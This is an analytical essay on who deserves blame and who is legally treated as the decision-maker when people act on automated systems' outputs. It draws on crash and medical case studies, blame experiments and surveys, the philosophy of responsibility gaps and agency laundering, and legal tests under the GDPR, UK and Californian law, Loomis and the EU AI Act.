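Tempe is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because Vasquez had considerable control. She had a brake, a steering wheel and a view of the road, whereas a loan officer who receives a faulty credit score has nothing comparable. Both sides' accounts indicate that she was not watching, so some blame seems fair. But she was the only one prosecuted, which fits Elish's theory. Uber had removed a safeguard and relied instead on one person's attention. Green's *Death By Uber 4* criticises the NTSB for naming the driver as the probable cause even though it recognised that 72 routine runs of the same route would wear down a driver's vigilance. However, prosecutors may decline to charge a company for many reasons, so their decision not to charge Uber doesn't show that they thought it blameless.

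Safety researchers often object to naming any single person as the cause. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents arise from combinations of factors and can happen even when every component works as intended. They would assume that operators generally act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. This is sensible advice for preventing the next accident, since an investigator who stops at "operator error" will leave other causes, such as disabled brakes, uncorrected. But it does not settle who deserves blame for the last accident, because a person can be at fault even if replacing her would be a poor way to make the system safer.

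### Whom people blame when a human and a machine both err

Elish chose her accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested for the pattern with invented crashes. In each crash, a pedestrian died after a human and a machine had shared control of a car, one as the main driver and the other as a backup able to intervene. Participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each was and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

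When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it, by about 60 points in the first two studies. Crashes in which both made a mistake are more relevant to Elish's claim, because the Tempe crash was of this kind. In those cases, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, though the difference varied greatly.

| Study | People in the analysis | Extra points for the human when both erred |
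|---|---|---|
| 1: short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: short descriptions, with different comparison cars | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: dilemmas between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study gives the best estimate for the American public, and 2.6 points is a small difference when the average rating was above 60. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

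The first study also found that a machine can receive less blame when a human shares the driving. When machines held both driving roles, the machine side averaged 68 points. When a human held the backup role instead and made the same mistake, the machine's rating fell to 57, although its behaviour was the same. This is close to Elish's claim that the operator protects the technology. Awad and colleagues worry that, for the same reason, juries will put too little pressure on carmakers to improve their designs.

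Across the five studies, the backup driver, who acted last, did not consistently receive more blame than the main driver. If this applies to offices, people blame a caseworker for being a person who made a mistake, and her giving the final approval may add little. But the humans in these stories could always have prevented the death, so the studies show how people divide blame between two parties that both had control and leave open whether people blame a user who had none.

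### How responsible users feel

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) varied control directly, but asked users about their own responsibility. The 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose a remedy or reject every option. A simulated AI system offered one group all six remedies and greyed out some for the others, leaving them four, two or one. In the last round every remedy led to a crash, and participants then rated who was responsible.

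People with only one remedy felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. People with four or six remedies did not feel measurably more responsible than those with two. Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in every group, so those who felt less responsible themselves did not hold the developer more responsible.

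Participants could also reject all the options, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. The formal right to refuse did little to make people with only one remedy feel responsible. A caseworker who may reject a recommendation but has nothing better to offer is in a similar position. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could add a worthless second option, a "pseudo-choice", to make oversight look meaningful. The experiment also complicates the case for giving users more control, because people with one remedy made the best decisions, as the simulated system had already removed the dangerous remedies.

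### Mock jurors and radiologists

For professionals, much of the relevant evidence comes from mock trials. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public whether a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer had met her duty of care. Each participant read one of five versions of a case, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient.

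| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; jurors knew that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; jurors knew that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. These jurors blamed her no more when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI, so they did not hold her responsible for the AI's failure. They blamed her more when the AI had been right and she had disagreed with it. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to go along with an alarm she doubts. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that this caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary follow-up tests.

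Information about the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient, particularly in the brain-bleed case. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right until someone tells them otherwise. The hospital and the vendor are better placed than the radiologist to collect these rates. If they do not publish them, she lacks information she needs to judge the alarm and, later, to defend her judgement.

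A follow-up tested whether the order of work matters. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. She looked at the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, once before and once after. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75 per cent) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) after two. The hospital, as the deployer, normally decides how many readings there is time for, so its choice can determine how much the radiologist is blamed for the same error.

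Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, had American adults, German adults and German doctors read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave 5.45 to a doctor who accepted standard advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The two German groups showed the same pattern. When the AI had recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated doctors who accepted the advice about as reasonable as those who rejected it.

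These experiments suggest that people are fairly tolerant of a professional who goes along with a system and harder on one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong, so the human does not always take the blame for the machine. The experiments used written cases and individual judgements, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together.

### Surveys of workers

Workers sometimes blame people higher up in the company. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey that TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, conducted in September 2026 among 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction and similar trades. In one version of the survey's scenario, an AI system drafted a workplace safety procedure containing a mistake, nobody reviewed it, and a serious injury followed. In response, 28 per cent of respondents blamed company leadership,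 28 per cent blamed the safety department, and only 9 per cent blamed the employee who had handled the document.

The combined share of blame for leadership and the safety department was 49 per cent when a person had written the procedure and 39 per cent when someone had reviewed the AI's draft. Adding a reviewer reduced the blame on the organisation by 17 percentage points. Some of it may have moved to the reviewer, which would support Elish, or respondents may have thought the company had done its part. Reviewers may also be scarce. In the same survey, 74 per cent of company leaders but only 36 per cent of frontline workers said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents.

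Other workers have no clear idea whom to blame. In a survey by Asana, a maker of work-management software, 20 per cent blamed the end user when an AI agent failed, 18 per cent the IT team and 9 per cent the agent's creator, according to Startups Magazine. Another 39 per cent said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports similar uncertainty among managers in a study from the Wharton business school. Asana and TRADESAFE sell products for organising or protecting workers, so they have an interest in finding that employers lack clear rules.

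Users can also shift responsibility to the machine. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,261 managers reviewed five documents containing planted errors. The researchers told them that the work came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, managers caught fewer errors when the AI had a job title and were 44 per cent more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves. One participant said that colleagues routinely blamed mistakes on an AI system called Kevin. In Fortune (2026), Kropp of the consultancy BCG says that software cannot be accountable and "some human person has to be responsible". This does not settle which person is responsible, though the manager who skipped the check is one obvious candidate.

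### The argument from control

The case for excusing the frontline user has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is blameworthy for an error only if she had control over it.
2. The user had no control over the system's error.
3. So the user is not blameworthy for the system's error.

People generally accept the first premise in ordinary life. If a car's brakes fail the day after a mechanic has passed them, few people blame the driver. Faas and colleagues divide the requirement into a causal condition, that the person contributed to the outcome, and an epistemic condition, that she understood enough about the situation. Of the elements of control used earlier, influence roughly corresponds to the causal condition, and transparency and predictability to the epistemic one.

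Whether the second premise is true depends on the case. It holds for the loan officer who receives a score corrupted by a credit bureau's faulty code. It is doubtful for the Allegheny call screener, who can compare a low score with a family's record, and for the radiologist, who can look at the scan.

The conclusion also excuses the user only for the system's error, not for everything she did with the system. If the electrician had brought his accounts to the bank and the loan officer had refused to read them, she could deserve blame for refusing, even though someone else's software had underestimated his income.

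A user often has no choice about relying on a tool, because her employer installed it and told her to follow it. Even a free choice to rely on it may be reasonable. Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases and nothing distinguishes the five in which it is wrong. A user who can do no better alone should follow it every time, although she knows that she will approve five errors, since she can't tell which outputs are wrong. Many people will blame her for choosing to rely on the tool, and they are right when something should have alerted her to the error, such as a patient's obvious symptoms or a date of birth that belonged to someone else.

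The prosecutor in Tempe relied instead on the fact that Vasquez had accepted the job of watching the road. Accepting a role creates duties, and a person who is paid to watch and does not try is not excused because the work is dull. But accepting a job does not give anyone the ability to do it. Elish cites research showing that attention tends to fall as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. An employer who knows this and still makes one person's vigilance the last safeguard is to blame for the design of the job. The user is then at fault to the extent that she fell short of what a conscientious person could have managed.

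Accepting a role may also oblige a person to explain what happened, whether or not she was at fault. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this "strict moral answerability". They base it on a person's earlier opportunity to take precautions, and apply it to people who set the rules for an AI agent before it acts. In an employment office or a hospital, the deployer has far more opportunity to take precautions beforehand than the frontline user. The user may still owe the decision subject an honest account of her part, but that does not mean she deserves blame.

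A frontline user who could have refused to use the system or reported a problem may be at fault for her silence, which is distinct from the error itself. She is at fault only if she knew of the problem and could raise it without unreasonable risk. The former naviHealth employees said that missing their targets exposed them to discipline, which is a serious deterrent for someone who needs the job. Reporting is usually less risky than refusing. A user has little excuse for keeping quiet if she has seen the same error several times and can report it safely, but a single odd result gives her little to report.

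The strongest objection to the argument is that control comes in degrees. Almost every user has some influence, so the second premise is rarely true. The best reply is to replace the first premise with a weaker one, that a person's blame for an error should not exceed her degree of control over it. The argument then no longer shows that the user is innocent. She will often deserve a little blame, but usually less than whoever set the threshold or designed the working routine, provided that they also had reason to foresee the harm.

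Blaming one party more need not mean blaming another less, either. Vasquez was inattentive and Uber had decided to switch off the brakes, and neither fault excuses the other. The participants in Awad and colleagues' first study seem to have overlooked this when they blamed a machine less because a human had also made a mistake.

### A nurse and a wrong alert

Suppose a hospital buys software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the software raises an alert, the hospital's protocol lets a nurse start a large infusion of fluid without waiting for a doctor. One night a nurse with nine patients receives an alert for an 80-year-old man. His pulse and breathing are fast because of heart failure, not infection, and extra fluid will collect in his lungs. She notices his swollen ankles, which can be a sign of heart failure, but the screen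 shows a countdown and the doctor on call has not answered. She starts the infusion, and the man ends up in intensive care.

The hospital has 50 nurses on its wards, and each sees about 40 alerts a year.

| | Alerts a year | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with heart failure | 200 | 50 (1 in 4) |
| Other patients | 1,800 | 90 (1 in 20) |

A typical nurse sees only four alerts a year for patients with heart failure. She has nearly a one in three chance of finding all four correct, so she can hardly discover the weakness from her own work. The hospital could find it by comparing the 200 alerts with the patients' final diagnoses.

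If the argument from control is right, the nurse is not to blame for the alert's error. The man's swollen ankles gave her some reason to wait, so she may deserve a little blame for starting the infusion. She would deserve much more blame if the screen had also shown an instruction to restrict his fluids.

#### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. The operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does, because she controls it. If the machine does not work as specified, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict. If responsibility requires control, nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody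 is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

The vendor and the hospital could both have found out that the model was unreliable for patients like this man without predicting what it would do in his case. Heart failure is common in hospitals, so the vendor could have tested the software on patients who had it, and the hospital could have counted 50 wrong alerts in a year. The nurse did not know of the weakness, and the vendor's engineers did not foresee that their model would confuse heart failure with sepsis, but most of the apparent gap in responsibility comes from checks that identifiable people failed to make.

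A real gap in responsibility would remain if the error had come from a combination of conditions too rare for any sensible test to include. The vendor might still owe the family an explanation, and perhaps compensation, without deserving blame. The same is true in ordinary medicine when a careful doctor gives a drug and the patient has an unforeseeable reaction. Learning systems may make such cases more common, but an organisation should have to show that it looked for the problem before anyone accepts that it could not have been found.

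#### Was the alert under meaningful human control?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, taking the phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. As Baum and colleagues explain these conditions, tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The test is whether the system would have acted differently if the reason had been different. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be properly placed to bear moral responsibility for it.

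If the software has no input about heart function, the alert would have been the same whether the man's heart was healthy or failing, so it did not respond to the best reason for withholding fluid. Tracking then fails, even though a nurse at the bedside could have stopped the infusion. The system may still respond well to another reason, the need to treat infections quickly. Baum and colleagues draw a similar distinction between proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, and distal reasons, which include a person's wider plans and values. An alert can serve the immediate aim of fast treatment without serving the wider aim of getting the patient home in good health.

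The nurse cannot satisfy the tracing condition because she does not understand the software. A clinical safety officer might satisfy it if she had studied the test results, known about the weakness and approved the protocol anyway. But if the officer had relied on the vendor's assurances, and the vendor had assumed that the hospital would do its own tests, perhaps nobody would satisfy it. The hospital could then lack meaningful human control even with a nurse at every bedside.

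The theory is useful for finding the right person to question because it doesn't assume that person is the last human actor. But it leaves open whose reasons a system should respond to when those of the patient, the nurse and the hospital's finance department conflict. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, so someone in an office miles away could satisfy the condition without being able to stop this infusion.

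#### Has anyone laundered their agency?

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases where a person who is responsible for an outcome obscures her responsibility by letting a tool or process take the action. They apply the idea to Facebook's automated suggestions for advertisers and to the algorithmic evaluation of schoolteachers, among other cases. Agency laundering is a separate wrong from the original harm, because it keeps people from demanding that whoever made the decision account for it.

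Suppose three nurses at the hospital had already reported that fluids had harmed patients with heart failure, and the medical director had left the protocol unchanged. He now tells the family that tested software detected sepsis and that staff followed the correct procedure. The statement may be true, but he is engaging in agency laundering because he has presented his own decision as the software's. If he had never received the reports, the same statement would be incomplete and perhaps careless, but he would have much less responsibility to hide.

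He might instead tell the family that the nurse made the final decision, which would put her in the moral crumple zone. This would have the same effect for him as naming the software, since both answers leave out the protocol and the three reports. He could avoid both by telling the family who approved the protocol, what the hospital knew and why it made no change. The hospital could keep using the software, because agency laundering means concealing responsibility, not using automation.

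In a responsibility gap, nobody had enough control to be responsible, whereas agency laundering requires that someone had that control. The director therefore has a motive to call the accident a responsibility gap and to say that no one could have foreseen it. Without the three reports, the family could not tell that he was wrong.

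## When does the law treat a decision as made by a human?

A medical director who says that the nurse made the final decision is shifting blame to her. In law, a similar statement can also change which rules apply, because several legal systems have stricter rules for decisions that a computer makes alone. One person's approval can take a decision outside those rules and make that person the legal decision-maker.

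Suppose a benefits agency's software refuses 10,000 applications a year. The law lets applicants demand that a person look at their case if a computer alone refused them, so the agency hires a clerk to confirm each refusal. This takes her 20 seconds per case, or about 56 hours a year. The agency still refuses the same people, but because the refusals are now in the clerk's name, the law, read literally, no longer protects any of them.

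### From "solely automated" to "meaningful"

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world by the role they gave people when governments use algorithms.

Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means or required safeguards for them. The agency could avoid these policies by hiring its clerk. They also don't cover most of the systems that cause public concern, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child-welfare offices. Twelve gave people an explicit right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. Green objects that this right helps only people who know about it and can afford to use it, and only after the decision has harmed them.

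Another 14 policies emphasised discretion. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision was likely to have a high impact. Ten of the 14 concerned American risk scores for criminal courts and child-welfare screening. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its screening tool in no way "dictated" decisions, because supervisors had full discretion.

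The remaining seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None defined the word precisely, but Green found similar criteria across them. Under these criteria, the reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output. He doubts that even this would protect people, because experiments on overrides had given poor results.

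The survey describes the position in about 2021. Since then, legislators and courts have tried to say more exactly what a human has to do.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the European Union's main law on personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explain that this intervention means input from someone with the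 competence and authority to change the output.

The regulation does not define "solely". In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The clerk with 20 seconds per case would fail this test, though the advice does not bind courts.

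In a December 2023 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice focused on a credit score rather than on the person reviewing it. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit bureau, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

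The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that the law's protection would otherwise have a gap, because the bureau could refuse to explain the score on the ground that it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know the formula.

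The ruling matters for the last human actor because the decision that the law regulates can now be one made before she saw the file. It also places duties on the credit bureau, the company that knows the weights, and a loan officer's signature on the refusal does not by itself remove them.

The Court gave no figure for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. But a high rate of agreement, as with the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi, does not prove that people follow the score. A court would also need evidence of what the loan officers would have decided without the score.

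The electrician whose rating fell to 57 would have a harder case than the woman in Germany, because the Court ruled on a score that one company passes to another, and his rating came from software that his own bank used. The Court's reasoning seems to cover the bank's rating too if loan officers almost always follow it, but this is an inference that the bank could contest.

The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI legislation did not change Article 22. The European Commission had proposed rewording it in a separate bill in November 2025. The new wording would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

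### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision taken since February 2026 is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what counts.

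A British statute now contains a word that used to appear mainly in guidance, and the clerk's 20 seconds would almost certainly not be enough. Like the SCHUFA ruling, the statute's reference to profiling also draws attention to the system's influence on the result. A loan officer who reads an applicant's accounts and talks to him is more likely to meet this test than one who has only a rating.

But passing the test now matters less in Britain, because the law permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British bank therefore has less reason than an EU bank to use a token reviewer, and the people it makes decisions about have lost some protection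 against solely automated decisions.

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed definition. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in matters such as lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide "without human involvement", and involvement has three requirements:

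- The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She must review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information.
- She must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all of these, the business does not have to tell people about the technology under these rules or let them opt out of it. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025. The dropped wording would probably have covered the electrician's loan. Under the final text, a similar case in California would depend on what the loan officer did with the applicant's file.

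The Californian definition is easier to check than the word "meaningful", since an inspector can ask a reviewer what an output means and what else she looked at. But people could still disagree about who meets it. The Swedish caseworkers knew what each category on their screens meant, but not how close a jobseeker was to the next one. On a generous reading, they were able to interpret the output. The definition also sets no minimum time for review. A claims reviewer who has to close 40 files in eight hours may have full authority but only enough time to analyse a few of them properly.

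### *State v. Loomis*

American courts have faced the question in a different form, because the issue in a criminal case is whether the defendant received a fair hearing. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him high risk on every scale, and the judge mentioned this when sending him to prison.

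Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its formula secret. He also argued that the scores described groups of offenders, not him as an individual, and that the tool improperly took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It pointed out that he could check the answers and criminal record used in the calculation. He could therefore correct the inputs but not question how much each one counted.

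The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in a sentence. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports with COMPAS scores must include written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

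As Green notes, the Indiana Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 2010. Both courts accepted risk scores because the judge kept discretion over how much weight to give them.

Polish counsellors had to justify themselves only when they departed from a recommendation. Wisconsin's duty to name independent factors is stricter, because a judge needs reasons of her own even when she agrees with the score. But a judge who has seen the score can usually find such reasons afterwards. The judge in Loomis's case later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody can test that claim, and he might sincerely believe it even if the score had influenced him.

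The written warnings also gave judges little insight into the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The US Supreme Court declined in 2017 to hear an appeal, so the ruling binds only courts in Wisconsin.

### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include tools for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, a system's "provider" is roughly its developer: whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.

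Having a human review a decision can take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. This seldom avoids the AI Act's high-risk rules, because they apply to the system whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as software that only prepares files for an assessor. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a bank could not use it for a credit-scoring tool by adding a loan officer to the process.

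Article 14 governs how the provider designs a high-risk system. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

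These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and they concern what the overseer is able to do rather than how often she does it. The most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. For listed uses such as lending and benefits, they must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions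 about them.

The division between the two articles matters in disputes like the one over nH Predict. If a European insurer used a similar high-risk tool, the provider might satisfy Article 14 by making each prediction easy to disregard. The insurer could then set a target that kept patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predictions. Even if staff could easily override the tool, whether they had the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 requires would depend on how supervisors treated people who missed the target.

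"Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, but Article 26 does not mention time. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a manager who gives reviewers 12 minutes per file breaks no explicit rule.

Some of the deployer's duties apply only to what it controls. It must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them. The electrician's bank could be responsible for sending the right bank statements, but not for a mistake in the credit bureau's records. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, so the log of the electrician's refusal should still exist when he complains three months later.

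### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can acquire the provider's much heavier duties, such as managing risks and documenting the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* summary, this happens when the deployer puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For rebranding, the wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently.

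A bank that used a general-purpose chatbot to decide who is creditworthy would fall under the last of these. The chatbot was not high-risk when its developer sold it, but the bank has given it a high-risk purpose. The bank therefore becomes the provider of a credit-assessment system that it had no part in training.

The original provider must then cooperate with the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, made this duty more specific. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot company put that in its terms, a bank that turned the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway would have all the provider's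 duties but no right to the information it needed to fulfil them. This gives the bank a strong reason to choose a different product, which may be the intention.

The law is less clear when a deployer moves a threshold. A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. If the integrator designed its lending software to let banks choose any threshold between 50 and 70, a bank that moves from 60 to 65 probably remains a deployer. Yet that change might affect more applicants than all the loan officers' overrides in a year. A deployer can therefore have considerable actual control over outcomes without taking on the provider's duties. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along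 the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### What applies in December 2026

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14, 25 or 26 of the AI Act yet, although the Act has been "in force" since 1 August 2024. A European law's entry into force often only starts a transition period (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Regulators can enforce a rule once it is "applicable".

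The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would rely on were not ready. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, as interpreted in SCHUFA | Applicable |
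| UK test of meaningful human involvement | Applicable |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 25 and 26, for listed uses such as lending and benefits | Applicable from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Applicable from 2 August 2028 |

The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change, but the Commission may now limit Article 14 and several other requirements for AI in regulated products if the law on those products already gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where, so makers of AI for medical devices do not yet know exactly which oversight rules they will have to follow.

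Systems of a type already on the market before the new dates generally need not meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly. The Act as first adopted set a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A frontline user in a benefits office may therefore wait years for the training and authority that Article 26 requires.

One duty towards staff already applies, but the amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

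Further delay is possible because companies still lack most of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### What the tests leave out

The table compares what each test requires of, or for, the person reviewing a case. It leaves out the SCHUFA ruling because the Court looked at the effect of the score, not at the reviewer's abilities.

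| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Influence over data or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | All relevant data | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| California | Yes | Must know how to interpret the output | Not mentioned | Output and other relevant information | No |
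| *Loomis* | Judge keeps discretion | Assumed | Not mentioned | Warnings about the score, but not its formula | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to override and stop the system | Design must make understanding possible | Not mentioned | Capacities, limitations and help with interpretation | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Yes, with training | Perhaps, as part of "support" | Not listed separately | Only the deployer, for inputs it controls |

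None of these tests explicitly requires that reviewers be given time, although time is one of the easiest things for an employer to withhold. A regulator could interpret words such as "meaningful" or "support" to include it, but could not plausibly interpret them to give reviewers a right to influence the training data or the threshold.

There is a serious case for counting such influence. Moving a threshold can change far more outcomes than a caseworker's overrides, as in the constructed example of the benefits agency. If the law calls a decision human because of the caseworker's part in it, the law is relying on the smaller contribution. It also encourages organisations to spend money on reviewers instead of examining the formula. Green argues that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate in this way, and let vendors and agencies shift accountability to the staff who operate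 the algorithms.

People affected by decisions may find a human reviewer reassuring regardless of how good the system is. Yurrita and colleagues showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday rentals, either with software alone or with software and a human together. Participants rated the combination as more able and more benevolent than the software alone. Neither the type of model nor whether the data were public or private had a clear effect by itself on how they judged the decision-maker's integrity. The study measured reactions to a description, and some earlier experiments found no benefit from adding a human. But if the result is typical, a token reviewer could make people less inclined to question a decision.

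There are good reasons to keep reviewing individual cases separate from designing the rule for all cases. If each caseworker could move the threshold, two applicants with the same score might get different results from different caseworkers, much as Dutch students once did when they applied for grants. A good caseworker may also know nothing about statistics. Baum and colleagues distinguish oversight of a system in operation from design reviews, audits and monitoring after release, all of which need different skills.

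A requirement of frontline influence would also be easy to satisfy on paper. The Polish ministry could have cited the few frontline staff on its design team as proof that counsellors in general had a say in the questions and points.

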